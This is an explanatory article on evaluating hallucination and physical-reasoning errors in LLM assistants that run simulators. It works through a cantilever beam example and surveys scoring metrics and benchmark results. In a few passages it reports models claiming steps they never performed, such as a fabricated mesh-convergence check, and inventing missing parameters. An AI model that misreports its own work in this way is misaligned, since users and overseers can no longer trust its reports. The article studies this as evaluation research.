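# Measuring hallucination and physical-reasoning errors in scientific assistants that use simulation tools

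## What is a simulation-grounded assistant, and where can its answers go wrong?

A simulation-grounded assistant is a large language model that can run a simulator and should take its quantitative statements from the simulator's output. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A simulator is a program that takes a description of a physical system, such as a bridge, an aquifer or a power grid, solves the equations that govern the system, and returns numbers. Engineers have relied on simulators for decades, but preparing the input and interpreting the output take training and time. The language model does both, so the user can type a question in ordinary English and get back a few paragraphs of explanation that include numbers.

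Researchers have built such assistants in several fields. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes one that turns a request to connect a generator or a load to the power grid into solver runs and then explains the result. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) presents JutulGPT, which uses a written description to build and run models of fluid flow in underground reservoirs. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) describes a similar assistant for the bending, yielding and cracking of mechanical parts.

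Grounding means tying a model's output to an outside source. Amazon Science's *Real-world grounding in agentic AI* counts datasets, physical principles and numerical simulations among such sources. A language model alone can write "3.2 mm" without calculating it. With a simulator attached, the figure should come from a calculation that someone could check.

### A question about a beam

A user might ask the assistant about a steel cantilever, a beam fixed in a wall at one end and free at the other. The beam is 2 m long, 50 mm wide and 100 mm deep, and it carries a load of 1 kN (about the weight of a 100 kg person) at the free end. The steel's Young's modulus *E*, a measure of its stiffness, is 200 GPa. The user tells the assistant to ignore the beam's own weight and asks how far the tip sinks, what the peak stress is, and whether the deflection is no more than 1/500 of the beam's length.

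Nobody needs a simulator for this. The beam is useful as an example because a reader can check every statement about it with a pocket calculator. The resistance of the cross-section to bending depends on its width *b* and depth *h*:

$$I = \frac{bh^3}{12} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.1^3}{12} = 4.17 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{m}^4$$

Standard beam theory then gives the deflection at the tip for a load *P* and a length *L*:

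$$\delta = \frac{PL^3}{3EI} = \frac{1000 \times 2^3}{3 \times (200 \times 10^9) \times (4.17 \times 10^{-6})} = 0.0032\ \text{m} = 3.2\ \text{mm}$$

The stress peaks at the wall, on the top and bottom faces of the beam, where the bending moment *PL* is largest:

$$\sigma = \frac{PL \times h/2}{I} = \frac{1000 \times 2 \times 0.05}{4.17 \times 10^{-6}} = 24\ \text{MPa}$$

The limit is 2,000 mm divided by 500, or 4 mm. The calculated deflection of 3.2 mm is 0.8 mm below that, so the answer to the last question is yes. The deflection formula leaves out shear, but shear adds less than 0.01 mm in a beam this slender, so a sound solver should also return 3.2 mm.

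### From the question to the prose

The language model usually doesn't run the solver itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the tool-calling exchange in five steps, and the beam question would go through them as follows.

1. The application around the model sends it the question together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the parameters it expects. One of them, say, is a beam solver.
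2. The model reads the question, picks the solver and writes a call: length 2.0 m, width 0.05 m, depth 0.10 m, modulus 200 GPa, 1,000 N downward at the free end, the other end clamped.
3. The application runs the solver with that input. The solver divides the beam into small elements, solves for the displacement of each and returns a table of displacements and stresses.
4. The application sends this output back to the model as more text to read.
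5. The model either asks for another run or writes the answer.

By default the model decides for itself whether to call a tool at all, though a developer can force a call.

Designs differ mostly in how much the model writes at the second step. The assistant in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025), which handles beam problems much like this one, writes whole programs for a structural solver. Upadhyay and Reinhart's model instead fills in a structured form, and templates written by people supply the equations. It writes code only when a part has an unusual shape. When the model writes more, the assistant can handle more kinds of problems, but there are more places for a mistake.

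*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) prints one short session in full. OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of pure water after a small addition of sulphuric acid. In four tool calls, it wrote an input file for PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator, ran it, opened a results file and recorded its answer. The file gave the pH as 2.75065. The four answers on offer included 2.750 and 2.751, and the model chose 2.750, truncating the number when it should have rounded it. The simulator's main report, which the model never opened, gave the pH as 2.751.

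### Simulator, document or memory

A model can also reach the same figure without running a simulation. Even with no tools, it can produce the beam formula, because the formula appears in many textbooks, and work through the arithmetic in text. It may well arrive at 3.2 mm, but the user then has nothing outside the model to check the figure against.

Retrieval is the other common form of grounding. A search program fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. For the beam, a good handbook would supply the deflection formula, the yield strength of common steels and the usual deflection limits. It would not contain the deflection of this beam under this load, unless a worked example happened to match. A solver can compute that deflection but provides no information about what a building code permits. Retrieval and simulation can therefore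 support different sentences in the same answer.

Many assistants both retrieve documents and run simulations. JutulGPT searches its simulator's documentation for working examples before it writes code, then runs the code. The documentation helps the model write valid input, but the numerical results must still come from the simulation.

### Where errors enter

An error can get in at five points between the question and the finished answer.

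1. The model never calls the tool. It writes a deflection from memory, and the prose looks just as it would if the solver had run.
2. The input describes the wrong problem. If the model swaps width and depth, the beam lies flat and the solver returns 12.8 mm, which is correct for a beam nobody asked about.
3. The model misreads the output. It might quote the displacement halfway along the beam, 1.0 mm, as the displacement of the tip.
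4. The prose adds claims that the output does not support. Around two correct numbers the model may write sentences about other lengths, other loads or checks that nobody made.
5. The simulator's own model does not fit the case. A solver that assumes perfectly elastic steel will accept a load of 15 kN and return 48 mm and 360 MPa, although ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 MPa.

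None of these five necessarily produces an error message. The wrong input is probably the hardest for a user to notice, since the run completes and the numbers look reasonable. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), whose assistant simulates underground carbon dioxide storage, point out that a completed calculation may represent a different physical model from the one requested. They therefore check separately whether the simulator accepts the input's format, whether the values are physically possible, whether the set-up matches the request, and whether the computed behaviour obeys the physics. The beam lying flat would fail only the comparison with the request.

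Lie and colleagues treat a finished run as a certificate of physical validity, because their simulator finishes only if it has conserved mass to within a set tolerance and its equations have converged. That is reasonable, but the certificate covers only the model that ran. They acknowledge that a description in ordinary language leaves choices open, and that different ways of filling the gaps give different but valid simulations. Suppose the user had written only "a 2 m steel beam carrying 1 kN". The beam sinks 3.2 mm if it is fixed at one end with the load at the tip, but 0.2 mm if it rests on supports at both ends with the load in the middle. An assistant ought to ask which is meant, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool-using models, cites evidence that models tend to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter instead.

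An answer can also be wrong because the simulator does not suit the case, even if the language model made no mistake. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) lists the limits of the force field, the approximate formula a simulation uses for the forces between atoms, as one cause of failure. It also warns that identical prompts can produce a flawless run one time and a silent failure another, so a single good answer is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable.

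A complete log of the session makes these errors much easier to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to check whether any run produced the right value, whether that value reached the model, and whether the model answered with it. For the sulphuric acid question, a run produced the right value and it reached the model, but the model did not answer with it.

### An answer in five claims

Suppose now that the assistant runs the beam solver correctly and replies with a short paragraph that makes these five claims:

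- (a) The tip sinks 3.2 mm.
- (b) The peak stress is 24 MPa.
- (c) Doubling the length would double the deflection.
- (d) A mesh-convergence check was run.
- (e) Mild steel yields at about 250 MPa.

Claims (a) and (b) come from the solver and are right.

Claim (c) is false. Deflection grows with the cube of the length, so a beam twice as long sinks eight times as far, to 25.6 mm. The peak stress does double, which may explain the mistake. A user who trusted (c) would expect a deflection of 6.4 mm and wrongly conclude that the 4 m beam meets its 8 mm limit. The actual deflection is more than three times that limit.

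Claim (d) is a fabricated claim, a specific statement that the model presented as fact without a source. A mesh-convergence check means repeating the run with smaller and smaller elements until the result stops changing, but the log shows only one run. The check matters because a solver of this type gives an approximate result that depends on how finely it divides the beam. For a different cantilever, Upadhyay and Reinhart got a tip deflection of 13.3 mm with 86 elements and 19.21 mm with about 95,000, against 19.20 mm from beam theory, so a coarse mesh can put the answer off by almost a third. The figure of 3.2 mm happens to be sound, but (d) gives the user a false reason to trust it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses the term "execution hallucinations" for fabricated claims in which a model reports a step it never carried out.

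Claim (e) is true and helpful, since the user can see from it that the peak stress is about a tenth of what the steel can take. But the solver did not supply it. The input included the steel's stiffness but not its strength, so the model must have drawn the figure from its training.

The answer also omits the length/500 limit, even though the user asked whether the deflection stays within it. Checking the five claims would not reveal this omission, because that only tests what is in the answer.

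### Terms for scoring an answer

Each of the five is an atomic claim, the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in much the same way. The sentence "The tip sinks 3.2 mm and the peak stress is 24 MPa" contains two atomic claims. Claims are sometimes harder to separate. If the assistant had written that a mesh-convergence check confirmed the result, one person might count one fabricated claim and another might count two, the check and its outcome.

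The judge, meaning whoever or whatever labels the claims, may be a human expert, a second language model or an ordinary program. A program can check (a) and (b) against the solver's output. For (c) the judge needs to know some mechanics, and for (d) it needs to see the log, because the wording alone doesn't show that anything was invented.

Two kinds of comparison show what the simulator contributes. In a no-tool baseline, the same model answers the same questions without a simulator or retrieval. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a set of geochemistry questions that models answered both with and without PHREEQC. An ablation removes one part of a system and leaves the rest in place. If the beam assistant had a solver, a handbook search and a program that checked its figures before the user saw them, three ablations would each switch off one of these, while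 the no-tool baseline would remove all three.

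## What does a hallucination-free rate count?

A hallucination-free rate is the share of answers that contain no hallucination under the study's definition:

$$\text{hallucination-free rate} = \frac{\text{answers with no hallucination}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A hallucination-free rate is the share of answers with no hallucinations, so an answer with one invented number lowers it as much as an answer with ten. Studies often report the share of answers with at least one hallucination instead. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, that share averaged 58.3%, so the average hallucination-free rate was 41.7%. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers, yet its overall score was among the best. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* reports that five systems hallucinated in 3.3% to 10.0% of answers on 50 clinical scenarios.

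A hallucination-free rate needs a clear denominator. The oncology figures are probably shares of individual ratings, because no whole number of answers out of 50 gives 3.3%. Three ratings per answer, or 150 in all, would fit the rates of all five systems. Refusals raise the rate unless the study excludes them, because an answer such as "I don't have enough information" makes no false claim about the subject.

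The alternative is to count claims. For a single answer,

$$\text{factuality} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad\qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims the source supports}}{\text{all claims}}$$

A study can score each answer by the share of its claims that are true and average those scores, or it can pool the claims from all the answers and calculate one share. The results may differ. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 10 are true. The answers score 100% and 50%, for an average of 75%, but only 15 of the 25 pooled claims, or 60%, are true.

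### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim-level scoring of long answers goes back largely to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked three systems of the time to write short biographies of 183 people. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model proposed a list of "atomic facts" for each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked each relevant fact against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, the answer's score is

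$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A system's overall score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, so presumably hardly any would have passed a whole-answer test. A hallucination-free rate could not have ranked the systems if it were near zero for all of them.

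Annotators treated Wikipedia as the truth, but the systems had not necessarily seen the pages the annotators used, so the score is closer to factuality than to faithfulness as defined above. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three annotation errors and one case where Wikipedia itself was wrong.

Their formula also assumes that every fact matters equally, which is awkward in engineering. A wrong deflection can change whether a beam is judged acceptable, while a slightly wrong yield strength may make no difference, but the formula counts each as one incorrect claim.

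Most current tools keep the same basic procedure and automate it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that a judge can check.
2. A search module fetches evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia or the web, for example.
3. A verifier compares the claim with the evidence and labels it "supported" or "not supported".
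4. The pipeline combines the labels into a score for the whole answer.

*ElementCheck* (2026) describes several ways to check an answer claim by claim. SAFE runs web searches for each fact. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves out opinions and advice. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when a preliminary check gives a confident enough result. For answers based on retrieved documents, developers commonly use the packages Ragas and DeepEval. Their faithfulness measures break the answer into atomic claims and check each one against the retrieved text instead of the web (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, *LLM-FACETS*, 2026).

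A simulation-grounded assistant needs that last arrangement, with the simulator's output and log in place of the documents.

Splitting answers into claims seems to work well on ordinary prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers hand-checked 410 claims that a program had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer. Another 13 made sense only with the surrounding text, usually because a word like "it" or "she" had lost its referent. Repairing such claims can introduce new errors. *TriQua* (2026) reports that VeriScore sometimes adds details that the original text did not contain. The judge may then mark the assistant down for something the splitting program wrote.

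The score also depends on how finely the program splits an answer into claims. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three claims: that Einstein was born in Spain, in Barcelona and in 1879. Only the year is right, so factuality is 1 in 3. A program that kept "Barcelona, Spain" together would give the same sentence 1 in 2. There may be no universally right claim size, since *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that the best size depends on the verifier. The whole-answer rate avoids this difficulty because the sentence fails however it is split.

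### Longer answers are less often clean

The whole-answer rate has a different weakness. Every extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims is clean with probability

$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Claims in the answer | Clean answers if 2% of claims are wrong | Clean answers if 0.5% of claims are wrong |
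|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 40 | 45% | 82% |

An assistant that writes 5 claims per answer and one that writes 20 can be equally accurate per claim and still have hallucination-free rates of 90% and 67%. To reach 90%, the second assistant would have to either cut its error rate per claim to about a quarter while still writing 20 claims, or write fewer claims.

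Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the beam assistant swaps width and depth, it reports a deflection of 12.8 mm instead of 3.2 mm, a peak stress of 48 MPa instead of 24 MPa, and that the beam fails a limit it actually meets. That one mistake produces three false claims in the same answer. When errors cluster like this, more answers are free of errors than the formula predicts.

The same claim-level score can correspond to very different whole-answer rates, even when every answer has the same length. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false. Factuality is 98% however the false claims are distributed. But 60 answers have no false claims if the 40 fall in different answers, and 98 have none if the 40 fill two answers completely. If errors were independent, about 67 answers would have none.

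The chance of error can also rise as an answer goes on. Min and colleagues found that all three systems were less accurate in the later parts of their biographies. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible reasons: early mistakes lead to later ones, long texts are harder for a model to keep consistent, and a model may use its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable knowledge later. If accuracy declines within an answer, the hallucination-free rate falls with length even faster than the table suggests. A comparison between two assistants therefore needs to include the average number of claims per answer as well as the rate.

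### True claims and supported claims

Factuality and faithfulness differ because a source can be wrong and a model can correctly state facts that the source does not contain. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates hallucinations that contradict real-world facts from those that depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. A departure from the text may contradict it or add a claim that cannot be confirmed or refuted from it.

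The cantilever from the first section supplies a claim for each combination:

| | Solver output supports the claim | Solver output does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The tip sinks 3.2 mm." | "Mild steel yields at about 250 MPa." |
| **False** | "The tip sinks 12.8 mm", after a run with width and depth swapped | "Doubling the length would double the deflection." |

The 12.8 mm claim would not count as a hallucination in a study that measures only faithfulness, and neither would the yield strength in one that measures only factuality, although the user cannot trace it to the solver. Models can also do well on one measure and worse on the other. *HalluScore* (2026) reports the two kinds of hallucination separately. Claude Sonnet did comparatively well on facts, with false statements in 35.79% of its answers, but had a higher rate of faithfulness hallucinations than GPT-5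 and Claude Opus.

Three of the five claims in the assistant's answer about the beam are true (the deflection, the peak stress and the yield strength), so factuality is 60%. The solver supports only the deflection and the stress, which makes faithfulness 40%. One claim, the mesh-convergence check, is invented, so 20% of the claims are fabricated. The answer as a whole scores 0 because it is not hallucination-free. All four figures are correct, and a developer could quote any of them as the assistant's performance on this question.

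If the assistant had left out the false claim about doubling the length and the invented check, everything in the remaining answer would be true, but the solver would support only two of its three claims. A judge who looks for false claims would count the answer as hallucination-free, while a judge who requires the solver's support for every claim would fail it.

### When there is nothing to contradict

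Studies of faithfulness also differ in how they score claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) instructs its judge to fail an answer that contains any information beyond the supplied text. A more lenient rule fails a claim only if it contradicts the text.

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much this can matter. They put 250 biomedical questions to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with five different ways of retrieving passages and once with no passages at all. The same model, acting as judge through DeepEval, scored the answers from 0 to 1:

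| Condition | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The model's faithfulness score was highest when it had no source text. The gap is well outside the 95% confidence intervals, so a larger sample would not have removed it. Bal and Puhan recognise it as an artefact of DeepEval, which checks for claims that contradict the supplied text and so finds none when there is no text. However, their description of the method defines faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim. Under that definition, an answer that made factual claims without any context should have scored zero.

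The beam answer would look even better under the lenient rule. If the judge saw only the solver's table of displacements and stresses, the answer's faithfulness would rise from 40% to 100%, because nothing in the table contradicts the yield strength, the mesh check or the claim about doubling the length. If the judge also saw the log, which shows a single run, the mesh-check claim would fail and the score would be 80%.

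*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It instructs the judge to treat substantive claims with no tool call behind them as probably ungrounded. A no-tool baseline would score badly under this rule even if everything it wrote were true. Neither rule can show whether a simulator makes answers more accurate, because each largely fixes the baseline's score in advance. That comparison requires scoring both conditions for factuality against the same reference answers. Faithfulness is still useful for checking whether an assistant that had a simulator kept to the simulator's output.

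### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions differ in which errors they include as well as in what they use as a source. *GridAnchor* (2026), a study of assistants for power grids, lists eight types of "cyber-physical" hallucination, including invented values, a flipped sign on a storage unit's power, values swapped between two parts of the network, and a stated reason that contradicts the action taken. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in tool-based answers, also counts omitting information that the tool returned, so a short answer with no false statements can still contain a hallucination.

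*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) uses a narrow definition of hallucination. It asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for designs in five fields, from drone aerodynamics to drug formulation, and some of the goals were physically impossible. A design counted as a hallucination only if its goal was impossible and it still passed an automatic check. Without the simulation engine, the model found a valid design for 26 of the 50 achievable goals. None of the 24 failures counted as a hallucination, because those goals were achievable.

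Some studies count tool calls or parts of a simulator's input rather than answers or claims. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) examined 814 tool calls by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and found hallucination in 9.00% of them, which it describes as relatively infrequent. At that rate, though, only 39% of tasks that take ten calls would be free of hallucinated calls if the errors were independent. *FEABench* (2025) measures "interface factuality", the share of the physics modules named in a model's code that exist in COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial simulation package. A model can score 100% and still choose the wrong module for the problem.

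### HalluWorld and a fully specified world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to remove much of this ambiguity in *HalluWorld*. They count a model as hallucinating when it makes an observable claim that is false in a reference world. The benchmark specifies that world completely, controls which parts of it the model can see, and sets a rule for conflicts between sources. For example, if a notice board in the world contradicts what the model has observed, the model should go by its observations. A program can then work out the right answer and score the response without a human or a second language model as judge.

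The worlds come in three settings. The gridworlds are small maps with rooms, doors, fires and floods, and they have 839 questions over 33 levels. The chess setting has 350 questions about board positions. The terminal setting has 529 questions about the records of software tasks on a Linux computer, each record tens of thousands of characters long. The questions fall into five categories:

- Perceptual questions ask for something directly visible in the current observation.
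- Memory questions require the model to track changes over several observations.
- Causal questions ask what an action or process will lead to, such as which tiles a flood will leave passable.
- Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer. Chess has none of these, because the board is fully specified.
- Compound questions combine evidence from several places.

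The overall hallucination rates varied widely between settings, even for the same model:

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

The chess figures come from the version of the task without a deliberately misleading line of notation. In the terminal setting, reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) and other models only 256, so part of the gap between them there is due to the difference in token limits.

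The averages also hide large differences between categories. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of perceptual questions wrong but 25.3% of causal ones. Extended reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on causal questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the terminal setting, GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of uncertainty questions wrong but at most 2.8% in any other category.

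Each question has one short answer, so length cannot distort these rates as it does for long prose. But the term "hallucination" is used very broadly here, covering a model that misjudges where a flood will spread as well as one that invents a file. The hallucination rate is therefore an error rate, and a good part of it measures reasoning. A lucky guess counts as correct even though the model had no basis for it.

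The definition also requires a world whose rules are all known, such as the solver's model of a beam. The rules governing the real steel beam are not all known. The elastic solver returned 48 mm for the overloaded beam, which is correct in that model but wrong for real steel.

### Reporting all three scores together

No published evaluation of a simulation-grounded assistant appears to report a hallucination-free rate, a physics-reasoning score and a completeness score together and define each, though several come close. Xu and colleagues score long answers in climate science, epidemiology and urban planning claim by claim, for factuality and informativeness. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) covers five crystallization tasks, on which the full system scored 4.1 for correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness, while the language model alone scored below 3.0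 on both. The full system also used fewer vague expressions (13.7 per 1,000 words, against 57.1), so its answers were more specific, though they could still be invented.

The oncology study does pair a whole-answer hallucination rate with a rating for comprehensiveness, though it concerns treatment advice, not physics. OpenAI's o1-preview would rank first on hallucination rate alone, at 3.3%, but raters found its answers completely comprehensive only 8.0% of the time. HopeAI, a specialised system, had a hallucination rate of 5.3% and was completely comprehensive 32.7% of the time.

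*PhysDox* (2026) reviews five general hallucination benchmarks, including *FActScore*, and concludes that they test whether a model invents names, citations or facts, and that none tests whether a proposed procedure is physically possible.

Separate studies of hallucination, physics and completeness can't establish how many answers pass on all three. Suppose 95% of an assistant's answers are hallucination-free, 90% have correct physics and 90% are complete. If no answer fails on more than one criterion, 75% pass on all three. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 90% do. Finding the actual share requires scoring the same answers on all three criteria.

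## How is the correctness of physical reasoning scored?

An answer's physical reasoning is correct if its laws, assumptions, steps and direction of effect are right, regardless of its final number. The reasoning can be wrong even when the number is right. The beam assistant reported the correct deflection, 3.2 mm, but wrongly claimed that doubling the beam's length would double the deflection. A grader who compared only the number with the solver's output would give this answer full marks.

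Evaluators mainly score physical reasoning by checking whether the final number is within a tolerance of the correct answer, comparing formulas, grading the derivation step by step, or asking experts for a rating. A program can also run mechanical checks, such as confirming that the units agree.

### A number within a tolerance

The cheapest method compares the model's answer $a$ with the true value $t$ and accepts it if

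$$|a - t| \le \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|t|$$

The relative tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{rel}}$ is a fraction of the true value, and the absolute tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$ is a fixed amount in the quantity's units. With a relative tolerance of 5% and a negligible absolute tolerance, any answer from 3.04 mm to 3.36 mm would pass for the beam's deflection.

The absolute term matters when the true value is zero. A beam under a purely vertical load does not move sideways, so a 5% relative tolerance on its sideways displacement allows no error. Solvers round their numbers, so one might return a trillionth of a millimetre, which would fail a purely relative test. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 mm would accept that result. Evaluators have to set this tolerance for each quantity and unit, because the same number in metres would be almost a third of the beam's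 deflection.

A percentage tolerance also works poorly for some quantities. The correct pH in the sulphuric acid question from the first section was 2.751, so a 5% tolerance would accept anything from 2.61 to 2.89. The pH scale is logarithmic, so an answer of 2.61 implies about 37% more acidity than the true value.

The larger weakness of the tolerance rule is that it ignores how the model got its number. In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) kept the rule but added other scores. Their benchmark has 105 classical mechanics scenes in MuJoCo, a simulator of moving rigid bodies. The model has 26 tools for actions such as pushing objects, advancing the clock and reading velocities, and it has to measure most of what it needs. In one scene, the model has to identify which sphere is hollow, and it can do this by letting the spheres roll.

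A numerical answer passes if it is within 5% of the true value, plus a small absolute allowance. Each run also receives six scores from 0 to 1, which a weighted sum turns into a final score out of 100:

| Score | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right, with partial credit for answers in several parts | 0.40 |
| Efficiency | Share of the allowed rounds still unused when the model answers | 0.15 |
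| Groundedness | Share of the quantitative statements in the model's reasoning that trace back to a value a tool returned | 0.15 |
| Action validity | Share of tool calls that return a result and not an error | 0.10 |
| Reasoning diversity | 1 minus the highest rate of repeated word pairs in the reasoning | 0.10 |
| Generalization | Accuracy on categories of scene held out for the purpose | 0.10 |

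None of the six directly measures whether the model applied the right law. Chan and colleagues ran seven models with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds of tool use. Accuracy ranged from 25% (Qwen 3.5 with 10 rounds) to 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20). Averaged over the four limits, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Groundedness | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 0.729 | 64.1 |
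| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.5% | 0.598 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.5% | 0.514 | 55.4 |
| GLM-5 | 45.2% | 0.744 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 41.9% | 0.702 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.7% | 0.544 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.6% | 0.712 | 44.9 |

Groundedness, or how closely a model stays to the simulator's output, did not track accuracy across the seven models. The correlation was about −0.2, which is effectively no relationship with so few models. GLM-5 had the highest groundedness but ranked fourth in accuracy. Qwen 3.5 was the least accurate by a wide margin, yet its groundedness was close to GPT-5.5's.

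The final score is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second on it but sixth in accuracy. It overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro only because it tends to answer early, which raises its efficiency score. However, Chan and colleagues also list premature answers among the common causes of failure.

Groundedness and accuracy do not always coincide in individual runs. In one scene, the model had to say which of two blocks would slide further after the same push. The scene file contained the wrong friction values, so the low-friction block moved 0.100 m and the high-friction block 4.001 m. Kimi K-2.5 identified the contradiction with physics but followed the simulator and failed. In another scene, Qwen 3.5 never got a 2 m pendulum to swing, stopped after 0.1 s of simulated time and used the textbook formula without measuring anything. Its answer of 2.843 s was within 5% of the correct 2.837 s.

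The answer key also caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. GLM-5 identified which of two ropes was under more tension, but it failed because the key gave the number of the mass on the rope instead of the number of the rope. Chan and colleagues used written rules to change 150 such responses, across 33 scenes, from fail to pass.

Accuracy on this benchmark also depends on experimental skill. On scenes that needed only one physical concept, GLM-5 scored 61.1% when the procedure took at most three interventions, but 1.7% when it took more. It scored 46.7% on scenes that combined several concepts with a long procedure. Difficulty with the physics therefore probably doesn't explain the 1.7% score.

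### Comparing formulas

The answer to many physics questions is a formula, which can be written in many equivalent forms. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 problems from high-school to Olympiad level, uses a symbolic algebra program to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference. It also gives partial credit using a measure called Expression Edit Distance (EED).

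The program turns each formula into a tree whose nodes are numbers, variables and operations. It then counts the fewest nodes it must insert, delete or replace to turn the reference tree into the model's. Dividing that count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives the relative distance $r$, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & \text{if } 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{if } r \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

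Adding or removing a whole branch of more than five nodes is penalized less than adding or removing the same nodes separately, because in physics a branch often represents a single effect that the model left out.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a wrong coefficient usually reflects a slip in calculation, while a formula with a different structure reflects a misunderstanding. Partial credit also gives more information per problem. They estimate that 500 problems scored with EED distinguish between models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong.

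However, the measure compares how formulas are written, so it can give the same score to very different physical errors. Suppose the tree for the cantilever formula $PL^3/3EI$ has 12 nodes. A model that writes 6 instead of 3 changes one node, as does a model that writes $L^2$ instead of $L^3$, so in both cases $r$ is 1/12 and the score is 52. The first formula is off by a factor of two, while the second doesn't give a length and its error grows with the size of the beam.

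The equivalence test has also failed in practice. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that existing benchmarks had marked wrong. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 100 PHYBench problems, and the benchmark's program marked every attempt wrong on 56 of them. The reviewers attributed 40 of these failures to the program, 13 to a faulty question or reference answer, and only 3 to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the reference answer of $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but received an EED score of 0.

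Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty questions and had a language model compare the answers. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Its published score on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems, was 32.3%. It scored 87.5% on the 54 problems that the physicists had checked and, where necessary, repaired. Low scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that current models can't do physics.

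On four of the six benchmarks examined, reviewers found that only 12 of 250 rejections were due to model errors. They checked only rejected answers on those four, so they could find correct answers that the program had marked wrong but would have missed any incorrect answers it had accepted.

*CMPhysBench* (2025) extends EED to more kinds of answer, including intervals, equations and matrices. Formula scores are still of limited use for a simulation-grounded assistant, because its answers are mostly prose and numbers.

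### Grading the steps

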